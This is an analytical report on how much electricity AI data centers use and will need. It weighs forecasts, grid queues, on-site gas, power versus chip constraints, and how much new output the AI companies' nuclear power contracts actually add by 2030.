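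The two institutions also disagree about past electricity use. The IEA estimates that US data centers used 154 TWh in 2023, an eighth less than the laboratory's estimate, even though the IEA borrowed the laboratory's method. Forecasts of US demand should probably include a margin of error at least that large, before accounting for uncertainty about growth.

### Why project queues overstate demand

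Utilities and grid operators keep lists of customers that have asked for a connection, and these lists produce the most dramatic numbers. In Texas, requests from large customers rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW in April 2025 and over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. In Alberta, Canada, requests reached 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

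Some requests to connect to the grid are duplicates. A developer that wants one 500 MW site may apply to four utilities and build wherever it can connect first. The requests add up to 2 GW, but the developer will build only 500 MW, and each utility sees only its own request. Other requests are speculative. A landowner with no tenant and no chips can apply in the hope of selling the site together with its place in the queue. Developers of real projects also tend to request more power than they need at first, because operators fill a building with servers gradually and want room to grow.

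Chip supply gives a rough test of the Texas requests, about 160 GW of which are for data centers. The supply of memory chips limits new AI servers to 25 GW a year worldwide, enough for 30 to 35 GW of new data centers once cooling and other overhead are included. The data centers requested in Texas would use that entire supply for about five years.

The planned capacity of projects that have gone beyond an application also exceeds what is likely to be built by 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, puts the pipeline of American data center projects with their own gas plants at 47 GW. Satellite images show that around a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 GW of such plants worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

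Queues still show where developers want to build, but they can leave out real demand, since a site that runs entirely on its own generators may never apply for a connection. Several grid operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, so a queue may shrink suddenly only because the rules have changed.

### The case for expecting less

Forecasters have badly overestimated how much electricity computing would use before. In 1999 the energy analysts Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued that computers and the internet would need half of US electricity within a decade or two. In 2023 data centers used less than 5%. Adding home and office computers would not bring that share close to half.

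Mills started from an estimate that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, which researchers at Lawrence Berkeley soon found was roughly eight times too high. He also underestimated how much efficiency would improve. In the early 2010s data centers did far more work with little extra electricity, partly because companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large, well-run facilities.

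That improvement is harder to repeat now. The biggest cloud companies' data centers already average a PUE of 1.13, and the lowest possible value is 1. Even if every data center in the world reached 1, the sector would save only 28% of its electricity, which is about two years of growth at the 2025 rate. Further savings have to come mainly from chips and software.

Those savings have been very large, and they are the skeptics' best argument today. Spencer and Singh report that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the median energy per text prompt fell 33-fold over the 12 months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). OpenAI gave an average of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT. Ostrovsky's figure for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy for developing the model and is less than a microwave uses in 10 seconds.

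Text chat uses relatively little electricity, even across all its users. Ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the internet searches in the world, would use 3.65 TWh a year at 1 Wh each, which is a high estimate. That is less than 1% of what data centers used in 2025, so chat alone cannot explain the companies' building plans.

The usual reply is that AI increasingly does work that uses far more electricity than chat. An AI agent breaks a goal into steps, uses other software, checks its results and tries again, often with no person waiting. Spencer and Singh estimate that one mid-sized open model uses about 0.05 Wh of GPU electricity for a text answer and about 50 Wh for an agent task with long reasoning. They calculated the second figure by scaling up the text the model generates over four to six steps, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Still, a thousandfold difference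 could offset several years of efficiency gains.

So far, use has grown faster than efficiency. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused sites used 50% more electricity, the amount of work, measured in tasks of the old kind, grew about 15-fold. The number of active users only tripled. The rest must have come from heavier use per person, automated use and training, though the tenfold figure may be too high for some kinds of work. Economists call this pattern a rebound, or the Jevons paradox. When something gets cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

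The forecast for 2030 will hold only if the rebound continues on a large scale. AI-focused sites would add about 310 TWh a year. If all of that went to agent tasks that each used 50 Wh in the GPU, and the facility used 2.5 Wh for every watt-hour the GPU used, people and companies would have to run nearly seven billion tasks a day, close to one for every person on Earth. If energy per task fell another tenfold, the number would be nearly 70 billion. Training and video generation will take part of the load, so the true number of tasks is lower, but no developer has published a breakdown of what its planned capacity is for.

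The IEA's reasoning is also somewhat circular. Kauf explains that the level of investment and the projected electricity use imply a surge in new uses such as agents. The IEA thus starts with the chips that companies plan to buy and infers that people will find work for them. If customers do not pay for that work, companies will order fewer chips, and the Headwinds Case will be the better guide. The failed 1999 forecast is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but growth of 50% in a single year is better evidence about the present.

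### Checks to run on any forecast

- Convert it. Divide terawatt-hours a year by 8.76 to get average gigawatts. If the forecast is already in gigawatts, find out whether it means capacity or average use, which can differ by a factor of two.
- Find out what it covers. "AI", "AI-focused data centers" and "data centers" are different totals, and a figure for chips alone is well under half of one for whole facilities.
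- Check the starting value. If a forecast has American data centers using much more or less than about 220 TWh in 2025, the forecaster should explain why.
- Work out the yearly growth and compare it with the latest actual year. A forecast that assumes growth will speed up needs a reason, and so does one that assumes it will halve.
- See whether the chips could exist. More than about 35 GW of new AI data centers a year before 2028 would exceed the estimated supply of memory.
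- Look at how the forecaster turned proposed projects into expected ones. A total taken straight from a connection queue is an upper limit at best.
- Ask who is forecasting. A utility that earns a return on new plants, or a developer that is raising money, has a reason to prefer a high number.
- Check the date. The IEA released its *World Energy Outlook 2026* in December, as Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports, and anyone relying on the April projection should look there for revised figures.

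## Judging whether electricity supply limits AI's growth

Developers may want 100 GW of power and still be limited by something else, such as chips. Whoever controls electricity can slow AI's growth if it is scarce and hard to replace. But when chips are scarcer, a regulator who withholds a few hundred megawatts mostly causes the chips to be installed in a different data center.

Electricity is the main limit on AI's growth if adding more of it would increase computing more than adding any other input, such as chips. A developer with chips that need 100 MW but a grid connection of only 60 MW can run more of them if the connection grows, but gains nothing from another shipment of chips. Economists call the limiting input the binding constraint. It can differ by place and by year, so one site may be short of power while the world overall is short of chips.

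### The case that power is the limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Much of its evidence is about how developers behave. When choosing sites, they put "speed-to-power", the time it takes to get electricity, ahead of electricity prices and the availability of land. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, they wait up to seven years for power. CSIS also reports that the big cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had, which would make power the binding constraint for those companies at that time. In Memphis, xAI rented portable gas generators, which cost far more to run than a large power plant, because a grid connection would have taken too long.

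CSIS attributes the shortage to a lack of capacity that planners can rely on when demand peaks. It calculates that this dependable capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk, although total American generating capacity has grown by 172 GW, to 1,318 GW. PJM credits nuclear plants with 95% of their capacity, coal with 84%, gas with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. At PJM's rate, the record 30 GW of solar that the country added in 2024 counts as about 4 GW. CSIS concludes that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

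Equipment and grid connections are also slow to get. Spencer and Singh estimate waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many places, two to three years for a transformer and around five years for a gas turbine. In 2020, buyers could get a transformer in less than a year, according to Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study. The magazine Works in Progress argues that debates about gas, nuclear or solar distract from the harder problem of delivering power where customers need it. If that is right, a new power plant allows little extra computing unless the lines and substations can carry its output.

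Speculative and duplicate requests inflate the connection queues, as ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) also warns. But these requests can still cause real delays, because serious developers may have to wait behind them.

### The case that power is not the limit

Anson Ho and three colleagues took the opposite view in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* They argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In July 2026, Ostrovsky similarly wrote that American supply would "probably" keep up with data centers.

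One of his reasons is historical. US electricity generation has not grown for decades, but neither has demand. The inflation-adjusted average price has stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000, which suggests that the industry stopped growing because nobody needed more electricity, not because it could no longer build. CSIS's own paper supports this, noting that the country added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year. That record is less reassuring now that turbine makers have full order books, and a national average price is weak evidence of conditions at one substation in Virginia.

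Ostrovsky's main reason is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even at a high price.

### What a higher price costs, and what a delay costs

Epoch AI has a cost model for a typical American AI data center with 1 GW of IT power. The site belongs to a large cloud company, uses Nvidia GB200 racks throughout and takes all its electricity from the grid. Owning and running it costs $8.5 billion a year. The model's assumptions about energy give:

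1,000,000 kW × 1.14 (PUE) × 0.71 (average utilization) × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion

Energy is therefore 7% of the annual cost, so doubling the price of electricity raises the total by 7%. To raise the site's annual cost by half through an electricity tax, a government would have to charge about 60 cents per kilowatt-hour, seven times the price of the electricity.

If the building is finished and the chips are installed but the power arrives a year late, the owner saves the $0.59 billion but still bears nearly all of the other $7.9 billion, most of which is for the computers. Epoch AI estimates that the annual total would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. These figures imply that the servers and network cost $25–30 billion to buy. The model charges 24% of that price each year to spread it over the equipment's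 life and give investors a return. A year of idle chips therefore costs $6–7 billion.

| Change at the 1 GW site | Cost in one year | Share of normal annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles | $0.59 billion extra | 7% |
| Electricity price rises fivefold | $2.4 billion extra | 28% |
| No power for one month | $0.66 billion with no output | 8% |
| No power for one year | $7.9 billion with no output | 93% |

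Paying double for electricity over five years would cost about $3 billion, as much as four and a half months of standing idle. An owner would save money by paying this to avoid a longer delay, so xAI's expensive generators look like a sensible purchase.

The comparison exaggerates the cost of a delay that the developer expects. A company that knows its connection will be late can order its chips later or install them elsewhere, in which case it loses the profit it would have made at the site and falls somewhat behind its competitors. Even so, a delay limits growth much more than a higher price does, because a company can pay the higher price out of its revenue and keep computing at full speed, while a site without power produces nothing. How much a delay limits growth in practice depends on whether developers can get around it.

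### Generating power on site

The most direct way to avoid waiting for a grid connection is to generate electricity on site. Most developers who do this burn gas in large piston engines or in turbines derived from jet engines, both of which start quickly and come in small units. Some plan to rely on them only until the grid connection is ready, then keep them as backup.

xAI's Memphis site, which it brought into operation in 122 days, shows how quickly one determined company can move. The industry as a whole has been slower. Spencer and Singh tracked 63 planned on-site plants by satellite, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the share of this capacity where nobody had started work fell from nearly 90% to 75%, and the share with visible buildings rose from 6% to 11%. The share at or near completion stayed at about 5%, or 2.5 GW.

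An on-site plant also needs more generating capacity than the data center uses. Operators typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available for only 85–95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Extra turbines don't help if the only gas pipeline fails, so the site may need stored fuel as well. It also needs batteries, because AI computing can change its power use faster than any engine can respond. Spencer and Singh cite a group of training servers whose power use rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

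All this makes on-site power expensive. Spencer and Singh estimate that it costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour in the United States with turbines that are available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. But switching from the grid to gas at $180–220 would raise the annual cost of the site in Epoch AI's model by only 8–11%, which a developer facing a wait of several years would willingly pay.

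The harder problem is getting the turbines. The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW a year. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, just over 40% of the world's orders, which implies a total of around 130 GW, or more than two years of production. Only about a tenth of the American orders were directly for data centers, so developers are competing with utilities for the same machines. A new customer may wait five years or more, as long as many grid connections take. Permits for on-site plants can also take time.

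Spencer and Singh expect 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants by 2030, which would meet only 9–20 GW of demand after allowing for the overbuild. In the United States, they would cover 6–13% of the growth in data center capacity. On-site gas can therefore help some very large projects avoid long waits for a grid connection, but most of the industry will still depend on the grid.

Companies and grid operators are adapting. Semafor reports that Google bought the energy developer Intersect Power, which gives it a direct source of supply. In January 2026 PJM announced faster connections for data centers that bring their own generation, according to S&P Global.

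### Using less power at the peak

CSIS's claim that the country has no spare capacity assumes that a data center needs full power during the most strained hours of the year. Norris and colleagues asked how much room there would be without that assumption. They used hourly demand from 22 grid operators, which together serve 95% of the country's peak load. They added a constant block of new demand to every hour, then cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the seasonal peak that planners already prepare for. The more the new customers would accept in cuts, the more demand the system could take:

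| Cut in new customers' annual use | Room for new demand | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours a year with no power. In practice it would be spread over more hours, because the new customers would keep at least half their power in nearly 90% of the hours with cuts. For the site in Epoch AI's model, losing 0.25% of its computing would waste about $20 million a year, far less than even a short delay would cost. The data center might not lose any computing, since Norris and colleagues also count switching to on-site generators or moving work to another site as flexibility.

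Few data centers have taken this bargain despite its apparent benefits. Ostrovsky remarks that they would already be doing so if it were easy. Some of the difficulty is technical, and some comes from how utilities study new customers. Utilities usually assume that a data center will draw its maximum power at all times, including during peak demand, and the upgrades needed for that case are the slowest and most expensive. In 2022, the Texas grid operator began offering to study some large customers as flexible, and PG&E, a California utility, has a similar program. The rules on who can order a cut in power use, and when, vary by state.

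In estimating 76 GW, Norris and colleagues left out transmission limits and the time that power plants need to start up. They warn that the country would still have to build new plants and expand the grid. The Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless cites the study as showing that roughly 100 GW could connect soon with no new power supply and no upgrades to delivery infrastructure. The study doesn't support the claim about delivery because it left out transmission limits. A region may have enough generation for a new data center at almost every hour but no transmission line with enough spare capacity to serve it.

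The study resolves part of the disagreement. CSIS is right that little capacity is spare when demand peaks, but Norris and colleagues show that a great deal is spare the rest of the time. For a customer that can tolerate occasional cuts in supply, the main obstacle is the power lines.

### Memory, money and local consent

Since late 2025, memory has been the clearest alternative to power as the main limit on AI's growth. A memory shortage limits production to about 25 GW of AI servers a year, because each generation of chips needs much more fast memory than the last. Spencer and Singh report that the leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. Fast memory also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to three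 weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to open. Chipmakers also depend on helium, and conflict in the Middle East has disrupted production in Qatar, which used to supply about a third of the world's helium.

Electricity prices have risen much less than memory prices. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's estimate that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, with data centers responsible for up to a quarter of the increase. The comparison makes memory look far scarcer than power, which is somewhat unfair because memory makers can charge whatever buyers will pay, while utilities cannot auction grid connections to the highest bidder in the same way. A shortage of connections leads to longer waits instead.

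Money could suddenly become the limit. Spencer and Singh estimate that an advanced AI data center costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, including the computers, which is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear plant of the same capacity. They estimate that the world's data centers will need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. The leading companies planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, nearly all the cash their businesses generate, so they are borrowing more. If lenders lost confidence, orders could fall within months, much less time than it takes to build a transmission line.

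Capital spending has kept rising so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter, and put spending in 2027 at over $1 trillion. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year.

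Local opposition stops individual projects. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed, according to a count cited by Spencer and Singh. The effects of opposition and electricity supply are hard to separate, because residents fear higher electricity bills, among other things. In January 2026, several governors, including Virginia's, pledged to make data centers pay their share of the costs and to protect households.

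### What happened to the projects due in 2026

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of the large data centers due to open that year would be late. According to the energy news site Latitude Media, developers had planned at least 16 GW across 140 projects, nearly three times what the industry had built the year before, but only 5 GW was under construction. Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get their electricity. In 2025, 26% of the 110 projects due had been late, and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor.

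Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. Since a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, almost none of that capacity could have opened on time. Measured by capacity, the shortfall would be closer to two-thirds than half.

People soon repeated the estimate as a claim that half of the year's American data centers had been "cancelled or delayed". SemiAnalysis objected that this described only the projects most likely to slip. Many were huge proposals from inexperienced developers who had no financing, grid studies or equipment orders, and no careful analyst would have expected them in 2026. On this account, the missing 11 GW is mostly evidence of inflated announcements. The objection is persuasive about the 11 GW, but it does not explain why projects already under construction run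 late.

New proposals slowed too. The energy analysts Wood Mackenzie found that American developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before (Munis 2026, in Fortune). But that is still as much as the world's memory makers can produce enough memory for in a year.

The biggest sites have kept growing. OpenAI's campus in Abilene had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 0.82 GW of IT power by late November. Capital spending in the first quarter was within 1% of Epoch AI's February projection, which would be surprising if many major projects had stalled. Spending is weaker evidence about power, because it includes chips that companies cannot yet switch on.

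The evidence in late 2026 suggests that chips, rather than electricity, are limiting AI's growth worldwide. In May, two Epoch AI researchers estimated that the amount of text the world's AI chips could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. In November, Epoch AI still reported that demand for chips exceeded supply. Companies would have less reason to compete for chips if they lacked the electricity to run them, although some may be buying early for sites that will open later. In the IEA's central forecast, the industry is already adding data centers about as fast as the memory supply allows, so extra electricity would probably add little computing capacity before 2028.

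Power could become the tighter limit on AI's growth once the memory chip shortage eases. New factories should ease that shortage around the end of 2027, while a gas turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2031 and a grid connection can take even longer. In Northern Virginia, power is already the limit. For now, a regulator who delayed connections there would mainly send scarce chips elsewhere. Once chips are plentiful, similar delays across many regions could reduce the total amount of computing.

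## Reading contracts with existing nuclear plants

New grid connections and gas turbines take years to get, so the large AI companies have turned to existing reactors. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle have all agreed to buy their output. The announcements tend to start with a deal's total megawatts, which can be many times what it adds to the grid by 2030.

### Why AI companies want nuclear power

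A reactor produces nearly the same power day and night, in any weather, which suits data centers because they also run around the clock. Most American reactors stop to refuel only every 18 to 24 months. Constellation, which operates the largest nuclear fleet in the United States, ran its nuclear plants at 93% of full output in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Under PJM's rules for dependable capacity, 1 GW of nuclear counts as much as about 7 GW of solar.

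Nuclear power is also low in carbon, which matters to companies that have promised to match their electricity use with clean supply. One reactor typically produces 600 to 1,100 MW, as much as some of the largest AI campuses need, so a company can cover a whole campus with one contract instead of dozens of wind and solar deals. The campus still needs the grid or some other backup for the weeks when the reactor is off.

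### How a power purchase agreement works

The buyer agrees to pay a set price for a plant's output, usually for 15 or 20 years. Nuclear owners seldom publish the price, so this example assumes $80 per megawatt-hour. In one common arrangement, the plant sells its electricity on the wholesale market and the two parties settle the difference, so that the owner always receives $80. If the market price is $50, the buyer pays the owner $30, and if it is $100, the owner pays the buyer $20. A 1,000 MW reactor running at 93% of full output produces about 8.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so a year of $50 prices would cost the buyer about $244 million on top of its ordinary electricity bills.

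The buyer therefore takes on the risk that electricity prices fall. It must also keep paying if demand for AI collapses, though it could resell the power. The owner normally keeps the risk that the plant breaks down or that an upgrade runs over budget, because it earns nothing on electricity it does not produce. A guaranteed price makes it easier for the owner to borrow, and the federal government has also taken on some of the lenders' risk. It lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor and has offered Vistra, another large owner, up to $4.2 billion for upgrades and modernization.

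The contracted electricity usually goes into the grid rather than to the buyer's building, so the data center still needs a separate supply from a utility or retailer. Amazon, for example, contracted for 690 MW from Constellation's Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland and signed a separate retail supply agreement for its operations in the PJM region (World Nuclear News, *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal*, 2026). When Meta signed for the output of three Vistra plants, Vistra (2026) said that the electricity would "continue to go to the grid for all electricity users".

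Besides a predictable price, the buyer gets the right to count the plant's output in its own clean-energy accounts. It usually does not get a faster grid connection. The exceptions are a few deals that put the data center next to the reactor, as Amazon initially did with Talen Energy at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania.

### Three questions to ask about a deal

- *Does it add output?* Subtract what the plant could already produce from what it will produce under the contract. For a closed plant, the whole output is new.
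- *When?* Payments for existing output can start years before an upgrade is finished, so the date that matters is when the extra megawatts arrive.
- *Where?* New output helps a data center only if the lines between them have room. A plant in the same grid region is a good sign but no guarantee.

### Contracts for continued operation

A large contract with an existing nuclear plant can include little new output. Constellation (2025) announced that Meta would buy 1,121 MW from Clinton, a single reactor in central Illinois, for 20 years starting in June 2027. The reactor could already generate up to 1,092 MW, according to Fox Business' *Meta signs 20-year nuclear power deal with Constellation*, and upgrades will add 30 MW. About 97% of the capacity Meta is buying therefore existed before the deal.

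The larger change is that Meta will take over from Illinois electricity customers in supporting the plant financially. Clinton's owner announced in 2016 that it would close the reactor because it was losing money, then reversed the decision after Illinois created a subsidy funded by those customers. The subsidy expires in 2027, when Meta's payments begin. Clinton's operating license also ran only to April 2027, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, was still reviewing an application to extend it by 20 years when Meta signed, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. The plant feeds the grid run by MISO, PJM's neighbor in the Midwest, so even the extra 30 MW does little to relieve a shortage in Virginia.

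Oracle's agreement adds no output. On October 2, 2026, the company committed to take some of the electricity from Point Beach, a two-reactor plant in Wisconsin that has run since the early 1970s. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) gives no figure in megawatts. It reports that Oracle would absorb about $300 million in rising energy costs that would otherwise fall on Wisconsin customers, and that the state's utility regulator must approve the arrangement. Oracle is developing a large data center in the same state, at Port Washington, so the location is better than in many of these deals, but the data center will add to Wisconsin's electricity demand.

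Amazon's 20-year contract for up to 1,200 MW from Vistra's Comanche Peak plant in Texas belongs with these two. Vistra has said it might add about 200 MW there but has not committed to it.

### Contracts for uprates

An uprate raises the output of a working reactor, for example with better turbines, steam generators and control systems. It needs no new site and often no new transmission line, so it is usually the quickest way to get more nuclear power from an existing plant. It can still take years, because much of the work must wait for a refueling shutdown.

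Google's October 2026 deal with Constellation is the largest example. Google signed a 20-year agreement that supports 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and a 15-year agreement for 2,700 MW that the fleet already produces. Only about a quarter of the 3.6 GW total is therefore new. News reports used different figures because Walton's *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (2026) gave the new output, while Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026) gave the total.

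Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in the uprates, or about $4.8 billion per gigawatt. An AI data center of the same capacity costs roughly ten times as much.

The first uprate is due by 2028 and the last before the end of 2032. The companies have not said how much will be ready by 2030, but we can set rough limits. If only the first reactor is finished in time, the gain is about 80 MW, the average for the 11 reactors. The upper limit is based on *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, in which Corio (2026) expects Google's agreements to supply nearly 25% of a federal goal of 5 GW from uprates and restarts by 2030, or at most 1,250 MW. Google's restart in Iowa accounts for about 600 MW and a smaller set of uprates in Georgia for up to 96 MW, which leaves no more than about 550 MW for the Constellation reactors.

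Corio, who heads Google's energy purchasing, also writes that other customers will bear none of the costs, but this refers only to the cost of the upgrades. Google's data centers can still raise electricity prices for everyone in PJM if their demand grows faster than the new supply. That supply is also spread over three states, and some of it is far from the crowded grid in Northern Virginia.

Meta's January 2026 agreements with Vistra cover 2,609 MW, of which 2,176 MW is existing output from the Perry and Davis-Besse plants in Ohio. The other 433 MW will come from uprates at those two plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Meta's purchases from Perry begin in December 2026, but Vistra expects the first uprate in 2031 and one more each year until 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. The US Department of Energy has offered Vistra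 a loan for upgrades and uprates, but Vistra must meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before it receives any money, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE offers Vistra loan for reactor upgrades and uprates* (2026). Amazon's Calvert Cliffs contract will add 190 MW between 2030 and 2032.

### Contracts for restarts

A restarted plant produced no electricity just before it reopened, so all of its output is new. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) calls the attempt to revive three closed American plants unprecedented.

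The contract with the clearest schedule is for Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money (the 1979 accident happened at Unit 2). In 2024 Constellation announced that Microsoft would buy the unit's 835 MW for 20 years, and renamed the unit the Crane Clean Energy Center. Constellation first planned to restart it in 2028 and now expects to do so in the second half of 2027.

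In September 2026 the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that Constellation has also asked the agency for an exemption and three license amendments so that the plant can run until April 2034, when its old license would have expired. Microsoft's contract lasts until about 2047, so Constellation will need a license extension to supply power for the last 13 years.

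Even this plant needed help with its grid connection. In June 2026, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. These rights let a plant sell dependable capacity to PJM. If the Philadelphia plant would otherwise have stayed open, the region gains much less than Crane's 835 MW of supply at peak demand. Crane's location suits Microsoft, which has data centers in PJM and wants to match their electricity use with carbon-free power.

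Google's restart deal is for Duane Arnold, a plant of just over 600 MW in Iowa that closed in 2020. Google signed it with the owner, NextEra, in October 2025. NextEra was then aiming to restart the plant in early 2029, which leaves less than a year of slack before 2030.

No AI company is a named buyer of power from Palisades, in Michigan. Its owner, Holtec, arranged to sell the output to rural electricity cooperatives. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* reports that the three plants, backed by Microsoft and Google, total 2.25 GW, which implies about 800 MW for Palisades. Counting all 2.25 GW as supply for AI therefore overstates the companies' part by more than half. Holtec hoped to restart Palisades by the end of 2025, but in October 2026 the Associated Press still described the three revivals as an attempt.

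### What the deals add by 2030

The table counts output as "added" only if the plant could not produce it before the deal.

| Deal | Type | Contracted | Added | Added before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Clinton | Continued operation | 1,121 MW | 30 MW | 0–30 MW (no date given) |
| Oracle, Point Beach | Continued operation | Not disclosed | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon, Comanche Peak | Continued operation | Up to 1,200 MW | 0 | 0 |
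| Google, Constellation | Uprates and existing output | 3,590 MW | 890 MW | 80–550 MW (estimate) |
| Meta, Vistra | Uprates and existing output | 2,609 MW | 433 MW | 0 |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | Uprates and existing output | 690 MW | 190 MW | 0 |
| Google, Georgia Power | Uprates | 96 MW | 96 MW | 0–96 MW (no date given) |
| Microsoft, Crane | Restart | 835 MW | 835 MW | 835 MW |
| Google, Duane Arnold | Restart | About 600 MW | About 600 MW | About 600 MW |
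| **Total** | | **About 10.7 GW** | **About 3.1 GW** | **1.5–2.1 GW** |

Less than a third of the contracted power is new, and at most a fifth is both new and due before 2030. Two restarts provide most of that fifth, so a year's delay at Duane Arnold would remove about 600 MW from the last column.

In the IEA's central forecast, American data centers use 202 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. The 1.5–2.1 GW of contracted nuclear capacity that is new before 2030 would produce 12 to 17 TWh a year at 93% of full output, or 6–9% of that growth. Palisades would add three percentage points, though not for an AI company. A reader of the announcements who counted all 10.7 GW would get about 88 TWh, or more than 40% of the growth, but most of that capacity is not new before 2030. Meeting the whole federal goal of 5 GW by 2030 would add output equal to a fifth of the growth. Against Ostrovsky's faster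 trend for American AI, the new capacity from the deals in the table would cover only about 2–5%.

### Does buying existing output only move clean power around?

Suppose a region uses 5,000 MW, of which a reactor supplies 1,000 MW and gas plants the rest. A 1,000 MW data center opens and buys the reactor's entire output. The reactor runs as before, so the gas plants must produce 5,000 MW instead of 4,000. The data center's owner reports that it uses clean electricity, while everyone else's supply, on paper, is now all gas. The purchase lacks what energy analysts call additionality, because it does not cause any clean generation that would not have existed otherwise.

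In this example, the data center raises gas use whether or not it signs the contract. The contract changes who can claim the reactor's output. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the data center runs on clean power at no cost to other customers, but it does not show that the contract made anything worse.

The owners reply that reactors close when they lose money, and that a plant saved from closing is worth as much as a new one. According to Utility Dive, Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argues that supporting existing plants is "just as impactful as finding new sources of energy". He has a strong interest in that conclusion, since most of what he sells is existing output, but history supports his argument. Three Mile Island's Unit 1 closed for economic reasons, and Clinton nearly did. Vistra says that Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley were on a path to retirement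 as recently as 2020.

Even a modest risk of closure changes the result. If Clinton had a one-in-ten chance of closing in 2027 without Meta, the contract preserved 109 MW on average, more than three times what the uprate adds. If the chance was one in a hundred, the contract preserved 11 MW on average.

The risk of closure was probably much higher in 2020 than it is now. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest have risen sharply, and a federal tax credit supports existing reactors through 2032 if prices fall. Owners also have other buyers, so they are unlikely to shut a working reactor because one customer leaves. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Constellation sold 920 MW of nuclear power under long-term contracts, including 176 MW to Walmart. All but 30 MW of the total came from existing output.

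License dates also help show whether a contract extends a plant's operation. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* says Perry is licensed until 2046, the year Meta's 20-year purchase from it ends, so the contract pays for almost no operation beyond what the NRC had already allowed. Davis-Besse's license ends in 2037, ten years before Meta's contract does, and Calvert Cliffs' two reactors would have to close in 2034 and 2036 without new licenses. At those plants, a guaranteed buyer could well determine whether the owner pays to keep the reactors running, but the benefit would come in the second half of the 2030s.

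## Reading orders for new reactors and fusion plants

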